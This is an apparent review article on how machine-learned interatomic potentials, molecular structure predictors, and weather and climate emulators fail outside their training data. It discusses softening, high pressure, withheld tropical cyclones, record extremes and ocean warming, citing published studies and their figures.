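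A uniform error of this kind is easy to correct because multiplying the energy by a constant multiplies every force by the same constant. Deng and colleagues fitted this constant to a single high-energy structure of the lithium compound, which raised the slope from 0.86 to 0.97. But the average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å, so most of the error was not uniform. Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten structures reduced the average error to 0.125 eV/Å. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Deng and colleagues wrote that one additional data point could effectively fix softening. In the abstract of the journal version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), they claimed more cautiously that a considerable fraction of the errors is systematic and can therefore be corrected efficiently.

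Newer training sets include structures with atoms deliberately displaced from equilibrium. These sets may not have fully resolved the softening problem, although Creed and colleagues credit one of them, OMat24, with doing so. Deng and colleagues note that GNoME, a potential trained on 89 million structures, still showed some softening. UMA-M-P1 also seemed to fail on Pt₃Co by making the structure too soft, even though its training data included OMat24.

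### Crystals under pressure

Pressure pushes atoms closer together than they are in ordinary data. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used DFT to simulate about 190,000 materials at pressures of up to 150 gigapascals (GPa), roughly 1.5 million atmospheres. As pressure rose, the largest distance in the dataset between an atom and its nearest neighbour shrank from almost 5 Å to about 3.3 Å. They then used each potential to find the lowest-energy form of the test materials at each pressure. The table gives average errors against DFT for four of the eight universal potentials and for two versions they fine-tuned on the high-pressure data. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom and volumes in Å³.

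| Model | Energy error, 0 GPa | 50 GPa | 100 GPa | 150 GPa | Volume error, 0 GPa | 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 33.8 | 116.6 | 253.9 | 346.8 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| ORB-v3 | 4.7 | 26.2 | 58.8 | 113.8 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| MatterSim | 11.1 | 40.7 | 60.7 | 76.6 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| MatterSim, fine-tuned | 73.5 | 21.0 | 26.1 | 31.1 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| eSEN | 4.1 | 16.5 | 29.2 | 41.7 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
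| eSEN, fine-tuned | 24.6 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 32.4 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

All eight original models predicted energies less accurately under pressure, with errors 7 to 28 times larger at 150 GPa than at 0 GPa. The ratios may be somewhat inflated, because some of the models had probably trained on a few of the uncompressed test materials. Volume errors rose for only three of the eight, probably because compressed solids are stiff, so a model can misjudge the pressure considerably and still find nearly the right volume. Energy errors accumulate over the whole compression. An error of 42 meV is small compared with the energy that compression stores, but competing crystal structures often differ by less than 42 meV. If a model makes the same error for both structures, it still ranks them in the right order.

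Loew and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the training data. The results for ORB-v3 fit this explanation well. Its developers had removed artificially displaced and rescaled structures from its training set, and its volume errors quadrupled, more than any other model's. But MatterSim had trained on simulations at up to 1,000 GPa and its energy error still grew sevenfold, while eSEN had no dedicated high-pressure data and was the most accurate of the original models, so architecture and training method must matter too.

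Fine-tuning on compressed structures reduced energy errors at high pressure but increased them at low pressure. It more than halved MatterSim's error at 150 GPa but made it almost seven times larger at 0 GPa. It lowered eSEN's error only at 100 GPa and above. Loew and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because the further training included too few ordinary structures, and they expect that mixing in some of the original training data would help.

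### Familiar parts in new molecules

A pressure of 150 GPa is an extreme condition, but potentials can also fail on small, ordinary molecules. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained potentials on DFT simulations of simple carbon chains, some with chemical groups attached. They then tested the potentials on different molecules made of the same parts, in five tasks:

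| Task | Molecules in training | Molecules in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chain extension | Plain chains of 2 to 6 carbons | Plain chains of 7 to 13 carbons |
| Fusion | Mainly alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids, whose group combines the other two |
| Duplication | Chains with one acid group | Chains with an acid group at each end |
| Combination | Chains with two acid groups or two amine groups | Chains with one of each |
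| Fission | Chains with one acid group | Alcohols and aldehydes |

Many models handled longer chains well. On fusion, duplication and fission, force errors were typically about ten times larger than on new snapshots of the training molecules. MACE, the best model trained from scratch, had an energy error more than a hundred times larger on fusion and about a thousand times larger on duplication. The gap was notably smaller for combination.

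Part of the energy failure comes from the tasks themselves, because some training sets do not determine the energies being tested. In a local potential, the energy of a chain with one acid group is approximately A + M + kC, where A belongs to the acid end, M to the plain end and C to each of the k links between them. Training on chains of several lengths determines C and the sum A + M. A chain with two acid groups has energy 2A + kC, which requires A by itself. But raising A and lowering M by the same amount leaves every training energy and force unchanged, so the data cannot determine A. In the combination task, the training data do determine the test energy, A + N + kC, where N belongs to the amine end, because it is the average of the training energies 2A + kC and 2N + kC. Chain extension also requires only quantities that the training data determine. The models did best on these two tasks.

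A constant error in the energy does not change how a molecule moves, so the force errors are better evidence that a model failed to learn the chemistry. In the fusion task, the force errors were concentrated on the new acid group, while the forces along the carbon chain were accurate. The models mostly predicted the direction of the forces correctly but got their strength wrong, on some atoms by almost as much as the force itself. The ratios exaggerate the failure somewhat, because the in-distribution snapshots, like the held-out calls of Thümmler and Kuroda, come from the same simulations as the training data.

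Fine-tuned universal potentials did not consistently beat models trained from scratch. But for a pretrained model, "unseen" means only that a molecule was left out of the fine-tuning data. Nourollah and colleagues found that MACE-MP-0, before any fine-tuning, had similar errors on an alcohol from the training set and an acid from the test set. Fine-tuning then greatly reduced the error on the alcohol and hardly changed it on the acid. They conclude that both molecules were already within the scope of the pretraining data, and that fine-tuning mainly adapted the model to the new DFT settings for the molecules it was shown. This explanation is more plausible for UMA, whose pretraining included organic molecules, than for MACE-MP-0, which was pretrained on crystals. Either way, the test is better evidence about fine-tuning on a narrow set than about what pretraining can achieve.

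### Why a low average error can hide a wrong barrier

Creed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a potential's error was only 0.008 eV for the system's energy but 0.74 eV for energy barriers, which control the speed of chemical reactions.

The two numbers are compatible because an average over test structures gives little weight to rare ones. If 999 out of 1,000 structures have an error of 0.007 eV and the one at the top of the barrier has an error of 0.74 eV, the average is still below 0.008 eV. Structures at the top of a barrier are rare in most datasets because DFT relaxations move away from them and simulations at ordinary temperatures almost never reach them. At room temperature, atoms are about 250 million times less likely to be in a given state 0.5 eV above the minimum than at the minimum.

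The nudged elastic band method, the standard way to calculate a barrier, makes the problem worse. It places a chain of intermediate structures between the start and end of a reaction and relaxes the chain until it follows the lowest-energy route. If the potential predicts a falsely low energy for a nearby route, the method tends to find that route. Softening also makes barriers too low. In the magnesium tests by Deng and colleagues, the average barrier error was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0 and 0.49 eV for M3GNet.

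At room temperature, an error of 0.30 eV in a reaction barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 100,000, and an error of 0.74 eV changes it by a factor of about 3 trillion. Even at 1,000 K, the larger error changes the rate by a factor of more than 5,000. A potential with errors this large cannot rank reactions by speed, although it may describe the starting materials and products well. To get accurate barriers, researchers have to include structures from reaction paths in the training data or recalculate the important points with DFT. DFT barriers also have errors, but they are usually much smaller than 0.74 eV.

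### More data, better training or more physics?

Researchers disagree about how to make the potentials generalize better. More data generally helps, but Creed and colleagues report that a dataset's composition matters at least as much as its size. Models trained on MatPES, about 400,000 structures selected for variety, matched or beat models trained on OMat24, which is 250 times larger. Large collections contain many similar structures near equilibrium and combine DFT calculations made with different settings.

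Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, argue that these models do poorly on unfamiliar structures mainly because of how they are trained. In their view, the models have enough capacity for new structures but have overfitted to the old ones. They tested four large models, two of which had trained on more than 100 million structures. They counted a structure as out-of-distribution if the size of its forces, its number of atoms or the pattern of links between its atoms was more than one standard deviation from the training average. Force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on such structures, even though this is a mild shift. For one model, MACE-OFF, errors rose even when the forces were smaller than usual.

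Two methods tested this by improving predictions without any new DFT data. One changes the cutoff distance for each new molecule so that the links between its atoms resemble those in training. The other, test-time training, first trains the network to reproduce a fast approximate potential, then trains it on DFT forces while keeping the already trained layers fixed. For a new molecule, the approximate potential supplies forces with very little computation, and a few training steps on these forces adjust those layers before the network predicts the DFT forces.

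The average gains were modest. On 10,000 new molecules, adjusting the cutoff reduced MACE-OFF's force error from 26.8 to 26.0 meV/Å. Test-time training reduced another model's error from 22.9 to 19.9, closing about 30% of the gap to its error of 12.9 on familiar molecules. It helped more as preparation for fine-tuning, where it cut the share of new data the model needed to reach its in-distribution accuracy from half to 5%. In a harder test, a model trained on only aspirin, benzene and uracil produced unstable simulations of toluene and naphthalene, even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. Test-time training made the simulations stable.

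These results show that the same architecture can do better without new DFT calculations. They are weaker evidence that training alone solves the problem, because the fast potential adds physical knowledge that the network lacked.

Kohata builds physical knowledge into the potential itself. His model gives each pair of neighbouring atoms the energy

V = f(r) [V_R(r) − b V_A(r)]

where r is the distance between the atoms, f fades to zero at the cutoff, V_R is a repulsion and V_A an attraction. The bond order b weakens the attraction as an atom gains more neighbours, because its limited number of bonding electrons has to serve more bonds. The model learns how b depends on the surroundings, but the formula forces it towards 1 for an isolated pair of atoms and towards 0 in an extremely dense crowd. The potential therefore behaves sensibly at both extremes, whatever the training data contain.

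The difference between Kohata's model and more flexible potentials was largest far from the training data. Kohata trained the model on a carbon dataset and simulated liquid carbon at 500 and 1,000 GPa. The structure agreed well with DFT, while simulations with ACE, a more flexible potential, became unstable above 300 GPa. Another test relaxed 2,000 random arrangements of silicon atoms to their nearest energy minimum. Two flexible potentials each gave some physically unreasonable structure a lower energy than diamond-type silicon, the true lowest-energy form. Kohata's model gave diamond-type silicon the lowest energy in all four training runs.

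However, the built-in formula does not guarantee accuracy. After training only on graphene and diamond, the model gave smooth energy curves for two crystal forms of carbon it had not seen, but misplaced their energy minima. The model also leaves out effects from beyond the cutoff, and message-passing models had lower errors on water. Kohata tested it only on silicon, carbon, water and small molecules, so how well it works across the wide range of elements that universal potentials cover is unknown.

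Other kinds of built-in physics have had less effect. Many potentials are designed so that rotating a molecule rotates its forces, but Creed and colleagues report that the gain in data efficiency often disappears when the models compared have the same number of parameters. Agdestein and Sanderse found a similar result for turbulence closures. Rotated molecules are easy to generate as training data, so a network can learn the symmetry from examples. Rotating existing data does not show how carbon behaves at 1,000 GPa, but a formula with the right limits can provide that missing information.

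No study has compared the three remedies on the same test, and they suit different circumstances. If users know the new conditions and can run some DFT calculations there, adding a small amount of well-chosen data is the most reliable remedy, as the ten structures showed for softening. Built-in physics is most useful when users can't run such calculations or don't know the conditions in advance, provided the assumed formula is right. Better training methods could help in both cases, but so far most of the gap remains.

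### Do structure predictors learn why a drug binds?

Some molecular models predict structures without computing energies. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs take a protein's sequence and the formula of a small molecule, such as a drug, and predict how the two fit together. They were trained on experimentally determined structures rather than DFT calculations. If a protein resembles those in the training data, a program can place the small molecule correctly from that resemblance alone, without modeling the forces that hold the molecule there.

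In 2025, Masters and colleagues tested four programs that predict where a molecule binds to a protein. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model relying on the wrong cues will fail. The test protein was an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. When they replaced the amino acids lining the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, the programs still placed ATP in the pocket, although the side chains that normally hold it were gone. When they used phenylalanine instead, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, the predictions were still strongly biased towards the original site.

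The glycine test alone is not decisive, because these programs always place the molecule somewhere, even if it would not bind, and the emptied pocket may still be the most plausible location. The phenylalanine test is stronger evidence of failure, because the altered pocket should have no room for ATP. Accurate predictions for known proteins therefore do not show that a program will detect when a mutation destroys a binding site. A physics-based energy calculation or a laboratory measurement can check separately whether the molecule still binds.

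## Can weather emulators forecast events stronger than any in their training records?

Most weather emulators learn from the ERA5 reanalysis, usually only from the years since 1979. If meteorologists lack observations of a very strong hurricane, they have to wait for one to occur, whereas a chemist who lacks data on a compressed crystal can run another DFT calculation.

FourCastNet, an early weather emulator from the chipmaker Nvidia, predicts 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, on a global grid of about a million points. Training minimizes its average error across grid points and training examples when predicting the atmosphere six hours ahead. A five-day forecast therefore takes 20 steps, with each prediction used as the input for the next.

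The years 1979 to 2015 supply about 54,000 six-hourly atmospheric states for training, but only 37 years of weather. An event with a 1% chance per year at some place has a 31% chance of occurring there in 37 years, and one with a 0.1% chance per year has a 4% chance. The extremes that did occur have little influence on training because they cover so little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

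### Removing the strongest cyclones from the record

Nobody can check a forecast of a storm that has never happened, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data and then tested on real strong storms. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record.

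They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly marks a cyclone of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the 1979–2015 data:

| Version | States left out of the training data |
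|---|---|
| Full | None |
| noTC | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the total |
| Rand | An equally large random selection without any of these strong storms |
| noWP | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | All with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The researchers trained each version of the network five times from different random weights, then tested the networks on all 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023, using 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

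Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is typical. Its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. Almost all forecasts from Full and Rand fell below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every noTC forecast had the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none went below 980 hPa. Across the 20 storms, noTC had some skill on the first day of intensification, but the intensification it predicted slowed sharply once the real storm approached 988 hPa. When started from storms already stronger than that, it predicted that they would weaken towards the intensities in its training data. A few noTC forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the rollout was becoming unstable. Rand succeeded, so the smaller training set can't be the cause of noTC's failures.

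The problem did not show up in the usual scores. Full, Rand and noTC were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. The noTC version even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as Full, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The noTC networks' training data also contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, whereas a tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour and has its fastest winds close to the centre. Pressure and wind speed are therefore tightly linked in the tropics but only loosely linked elsewhere.

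The networks did better when their training data still included strong tropical storms from another ocean. Both noWP and noNA predicted intensification for every test storm in the basin whose strong storms were missing from their training data, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. noWP matched Full on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, but otherwise both networks usually did worse than Full. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained fewer intense storms. That explanation fits the Western Pacific better than the North Atlantic, since the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the cyclones left out of noTC and the North Atlantic for 9%.

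The networks can therefore apply a pattern of intensification learned in one ocean to another, even though their inputs implicitly identify the location. They failed to extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 storms to the development of much stronger ones. In the terms used earlier for atoms, a strong Atlantic hurricane is a near neighbour of a Pacific typhoon of the same strength, but not of a Category 2 storm.

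A missing physical law does not explain the failure. Above the lowest layer of air, a cyclone's winds approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. The forecasts of both Full and noTC violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, by similar amounts. Since Full could forecast Category 5 storms anyway, Sun and colleagues conclude that noTC mainly lacked examples. They doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough.

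The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme. The test storms were also much stronger than the strongest training storms, probably by a wider margin than the next real record storm will exceed the current record. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in other emulators that learn to predict the next atmospheric state from the current one, but they did not test any.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

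In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues examined events that exceeded past records by smaller margins. They compared three emulators, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The records were the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, 162,751 observations broke a heat record, 32,991 a cold record and 53,345 a wind record.

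The emulators were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly all forecast lengths, with the largest gap in short forecasts. The emulators' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an observation broke the record, because they predicted heat records too cool and cold records too warm. This pattern resembles a soft cap near the local record. A strict cap at the old record would make the error grow by at least one degree for each extra degree of the new one. HRES's error on cold records was nearly constant as the margin grew, and it underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly.

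### Is the shortfall a failure to extrapolate?

A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, so it rarely forecasts a record. Suppose the weather on some day leads to 36 °C with 70% probability or 40 °C with 30% probability, and the local record is 38 °C. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 37.2 °C, which is below the record, although 30% of such days break it. The network would underpredict these records even if its training data contained many days at 40 °C.

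Scoring forecasts only on days with records also hides false alarms, so it rewards a model that predicts records too often. Zhang and colleagues also measured false alarms, and HRES again beat GraphCast. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with operational versions of three emulators in 2022 and found that the ranking depended on the score. HRES won when only record days were scored, while a score that counts false alarms, and weights them more heavily than misses, favoured the emulators at longer forecast lengths. The table shows why the rankings differed.

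| Model | Missed heat records | Missed cold records | Missed wind records | False heat records | False cold records | False wind records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 49% | 62% | 65% | 46% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% | 50% | 43% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% | 50% | 37% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% | 29% | 22% | 36% |

The miss rate is the share of actual records that the model did not predict, and the false-record rate is the share of predicted records that did not occur. HRES predicted 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and Aurora predicted 0.4 times as many.

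In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) statistically corrected every model's forecasts before scoring them. After the correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings, including on records. However, the correction used outcomes from the test year itself, which a forecaster facing an unprecedented event would not have. The result shows that the forecasts rank days well by how extreme they are, which is possible even if the forecasts are always too mild.

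Averaging explains why the emulators predict too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. HRES produces one possible outcome instead of an average. In the example above, on the days that reach 40 °C, a random draw from the two outcomes has an average squared error of 11.2, while the average forecast of 37.2 °C has a squared error of 7.8. Even a perfect random draw would therefore have larger errors than the average on record days. HRES predicted too many heat records, which can explain part of its lead on heat records, but its counts of cold and wind records were about right, so the emulators may also have a real weakness.

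### The newest models

Recent emulators avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes with realistic variety. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For three-day forecasts of whether a record would be broken, WeatherNext 2's error score was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction of the physics ensemble almost eliminated the difference in how many records exceeded every member, but not the difference in error scores.

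The emulators' advantage over the physics ensemble depends partly on the reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The advantage was clear against the operational analysis, on which both emulators had been fine-tuned, but inconsistent against ERA5. Both emulators also predicted records better than the physics ensemble when compared with weather station data, which is a more independent check.

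This is strong evidence that the newest emulators are the better tool for forecasting heat records of the kind now occurring. As Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, it is weaker evidence about extrapolation. A record July temperature in London can be ordinary in Madrid, and the cyclone experiment suggests that emulators can transfer patterns learned in one place to another. Zhang and colleagues call a case out-of-distribution if it exceeds the local training range, but the training data may contain many similar cases from other places.

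Tropical cyclones are harder to forecast, especially their peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues tested new emulators on 178 storms, and in 2025 WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Both emulators had trained on ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds, and fine-tuning on better data had not removed the bias. Correcting an emulator's output can help. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) adjusted the output of ECMWF's own emulator and matched the operational state of the art on wind speed and central pressure up to seven days ahead.

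None of these comparisons of operational models removed extreme events from training. Wessel and colleagues recommend doing so as a next step.

### Adding rare events to the training data

If emulators mainly lack examples of extreme events, physics models could supply them. Running such a model until a once-in-a-thousand-years heat wave appears takes far too long, so Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues used an emulator to guide the search in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025). They trained the emulator on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a fast and fairly simple climate model, and ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel. At regular intervals, the emulator forecast which simulations were heading towards a heat wave. An algorithm copied the promising ones, stopped others and adjusted their statistical weights so that the estimated probabilities stayed correct.

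Lancelin and colleagues used an emulator to rank simulations run with PlaSim, a physics-based model that produced the heat waves. This method estimated the frequency of heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The estimates agreed with a direct run of 50,000 simulated summers, and the method was up to about 100 times faster. When the emulator ran alone for 50,000 summers, it misjudged even heat waves that occur about once a decade. The study does not address whether PlaSim's rare heat waves match those in the real atmosphere.

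The next step is to train an emulator on such events. A press release from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM), carried by Smart Cities Dive, said researchers at the University of Chicago, New York University and elsewhere had found that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an emulator's forecasts of gray swans. The release is based on *Forecasting the Unseen*, a *SIAM News* article in which Sun and colleagues summarize their 2025 cyclone experiment, but the article contains no test with five events. The closest research source, a conference abstract titled *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* (Hassanzadeh, 2026), states that a few samples from a physics model can be enough for fine-tuning but gives no error figures. The idea is plausible, since training on ten structures corrected much of the error in a learned interatomic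 potential. But fine-tuning on compressed crystals also made some potentials less accurate on ordinary ones, so a convincing test would have to report accuracy on everyday weather too.

Another way to produce training examples is to alter real storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from the conditions that led to Hurricane Fiona in 2022 and searched for small changes that would make a weather model turn Fiona into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm followed a path similar to Sandy's, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. Such storms are useful for training only if the model that produces them is reliable at those intensities.

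The clearest success on deliberately withheld extremes comes from a generator of rainfall scenarios rather than a forecast model. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) removed the 96 most extreme storm sequences in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. They then gave the model the opening hours of each storm and had it generate 32 continuations. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. But they also instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict from the early rain that the storm would be extreme. noTC had no such instruction for Hurricane Lee. They also defined extremes by the combination of duration and intensity, so a withheld storm could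 have a peak intensity that already occurred in shorter training storms.

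## Can climate emulators predict a warmer world?

A local heat record may resemble ordinary weather somewhere else, but if the whole ocean warms by several degrees, the hottest and most humid places will reach conditions that exist nowhere today. Climate researchers would still like to use emulators to project climate change, because it takes many long simulations. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) report in *ACE2-SOM* that their physics-based atmosphere model completes about 11 simulated years per day and their emulator of it about 1,500.

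### Warming the ocean by 2 K

A standard test of a climate model raises the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere and keeps carbon dioxide fixed. Both are forcings, meaning conditions that the user imposes on the model. Physics-based models agree on much of how the atmosphere responds.

In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) ran this test with 2 K of warming on three models trained on ERA5: ACE2, the hybrid NeuralGCM and Nvidia's cBottle. cBottle generates the state of the atmosphere directly from a map of monthly sea temperatures, without stepping through time. All three reproduced today's average climate reasonably well. The table compares their responses to the warmer ocean with that of AM4, a physics-based model.

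| Response to 2 K of ocean warming | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rainfall | About 3% more per K | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Heaviest 0.1% of daily rain, tropics | 4.6% more per K | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Land temperature | Rises more than the ocean's | Rises more than the ocean's | Rises in some places, falls in others | No extra warming |
| Tropical air at high altitude | Warms more than the surface | Warms more than the surface | Warms about as much as the surface | Warms about as much as the surface |
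| Energy balance with space | Loses more energy | Not in its output | Loses slightly more | Gains energy |

The last row matters because a warmer planet normally loses more energy to space, which limits the warming. cBottle's atmosphere gained energy instead, so the warming would run away if its ocean could respond.

Rainfall probably transferred well because today's data already contain the relationships behind it. Warm air can hold more water vapour, and tropical rain increases steeply once the air above a place holds more than about 50 mm of water. Both effects are visible in the differences between warm and cool places. Luck also contributed to the agreement on average rainfall, because two errors partly cancel. In a warmer climate, the amount of vapour needed for heavy rain should rise, but in some of the emulators it rose too little, which produces too much rain. At the highest vapour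 levels, rain increased too little in all three emulators.

The extra warming over land has a less direct cause. Rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses. Warmer air holds more vapour, so the tropical air several kilometres up warms more than the sea below it. Winds keep temperatures at that height similar over land and ocean. Over dry land little vapour condenses, so the temperature difference between the ground and the upper air hardly changes. If the ocean surface warms by 2 K and the upper air by 3 K, dry land also warms by about 3 K.

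The air's motion is essential to this mechanism, and NeuralGCM's solver computes it from physical equations, while ACE2 and cBottle infer its effects from data. Zhang and Merlis suggest that this is why NeuralGCM got the land and the upper air right. Its high-altitude winds also strengthened as they did in AM4, which the equations require when temperatures aloft change in this way. NeuralGCM was also trained differently from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver.

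NeuralGCM's solver does not guarantee a good result. The model cooled the stratosphere far too much, and it became unstable when Zhang and Merlis gave it the same warmed sea temperatures as ACE2, so they had to use a slightly different set. An earlier version did worse under stronger warming, and its global temperature drifted severely when the ocean was 4 K warmer, according to Han, Zhang and colleagues in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*.

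Zhang and Merlis also warmed only a patch of ocean in cBottle, and the energy balance responded in the right direction. The training data include regional warming during El Niño events, when the tropical Pacific warms for several months, but nothing close to a uniformly warmer ocean.

### Forecasts that lag behind the climate

Some emulators already produce forecasts that are too cold for the present climate. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined land temperature forecasts from Pangu-Weather and a newer version of FourCastNet for the northern winters of 2020 to 2025. Pangu's training data end in 2017 and FourCastNet's in 2015. Two days ahead, the forecasts were too cold by an average of 0.26 K for Pangu and 0.35 K for FourCastNet. Nine days ahead, the errors were 0.07 K for Pangu and 0.45 K for FourCastNet. The forecasts most closely resembled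 the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

The cold bias in FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts was largest when the forecasts were hottest. It was 0.91 K in the warmest tenth of forecasts and almost zero in the coldest tenth. Only 6.5% of the training data was as hot as the hottest tenth of recent days, while 18% was as cold as the coldest tenth. This is consistent with the forecasts being pulled toward the average of the training data. But the forecasts started from the US weather service's analysis, and Landsberg and Barnes judged them against ERA5, so differences between the two datasets could account for part of the bias.

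ACE2 had a similar bias of 0.35 K on the years 1996 to 2010, even though it received the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Its training data covered 1940 to 1995 and most years from 2011 to 2022, so it included warmer years than the test period. Landsberg and Barnes found the largest errors in the regions and seasons that had warmed fastest. Training on warmer years therefore did not remove the bias, perhaps because most of the data came from colder decades.

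### Two inputs that always rise together

ACE2 receives sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide as separate inputs, but in the historical record the two have risen together. A toy case shows the problem. Suppose that land warms by 1.5 K for every 1 K of ocean warming and that carbon dioxide has no separate effect on it. Measure carbon dioxide in units chosen so that it rose by one unit for every 1 K of ocean warming. A modeller fits the formula

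land warming = a × ocean warming + b × carbon dioxide rise

In the training data the two inputs are always equal, so the formula reduces to (a + b) × ocean warming. Any a and b that add up to 1.5 fit perfectly. The predictions differ only when the inputs separate:

| a | b | Ocean 4 K warmer, carbon dioxide fixed | Carbon dioxide 4 units higher, ocean unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 K | 0 K |
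| 0.5 | 1 | 2 K | 4 K |
| −0.5 | 2 | −2 K | 8 K |

The first row gives the true coefficients. With the second row's coefficients, an emulator predicts 2 K of land warming instead of 6 K. With the third row's coefficients, land cools when the ocean warms, as it did in parts of ACE2's simulation. The last column shows the opposite error, with land warming at once although the ocean has not changed. Held-out historical data cannot reveal these errors, because the inputs rise together there too.

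A version of ACE2 trained on a physics-based model called SHiELD shows the same behaviour. Clark and colleagues reran it from 1979 to 2020 with observed sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level. The air near the surface warmed by only about 0.3 K, much less than in SHiELD, because the emulator depended too much on carbon dioxide. When they made the ocean 4 K warmer than observed, the land cooled.

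The network's inductive bias also matters, since correlated inputs cannot fully explain the errors. cBottle also warmed the land too little, even though its only forcing input is sea temperature. Clark and colleagues cite a comparison of emulators trained on ERA5 without carbon dioxide as an input, in which two other designs responded more realistically to a warmer ocean than a version of ACE2 did.

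### Training runs that separate the ocean from carbon dioxide

ACE2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and its successors provide the clearest test of a remedy. The first, ACE2-SOM, has an ocean that can respond to the atmosphere. It treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer of water, called a slab ocean, whose temperature T follows

ρch dT/dt = F + Q

Here ρ is the density of water, c its heat capacity per kilogram, h the depth of the layer, F the energy flowing in from the air and Q a fixed term for the heat that ocean currents carry. For a layer 50 m deep, ρch is about 200 million joules per square metre per kelvin. Quadrupling carbon dioxide initially traps roughly 8 watts per square metre, which would warm this layer by about 1.3 K in a year. The ocean therefore takes years to adjust, which delays most of the atmosphere's warming.

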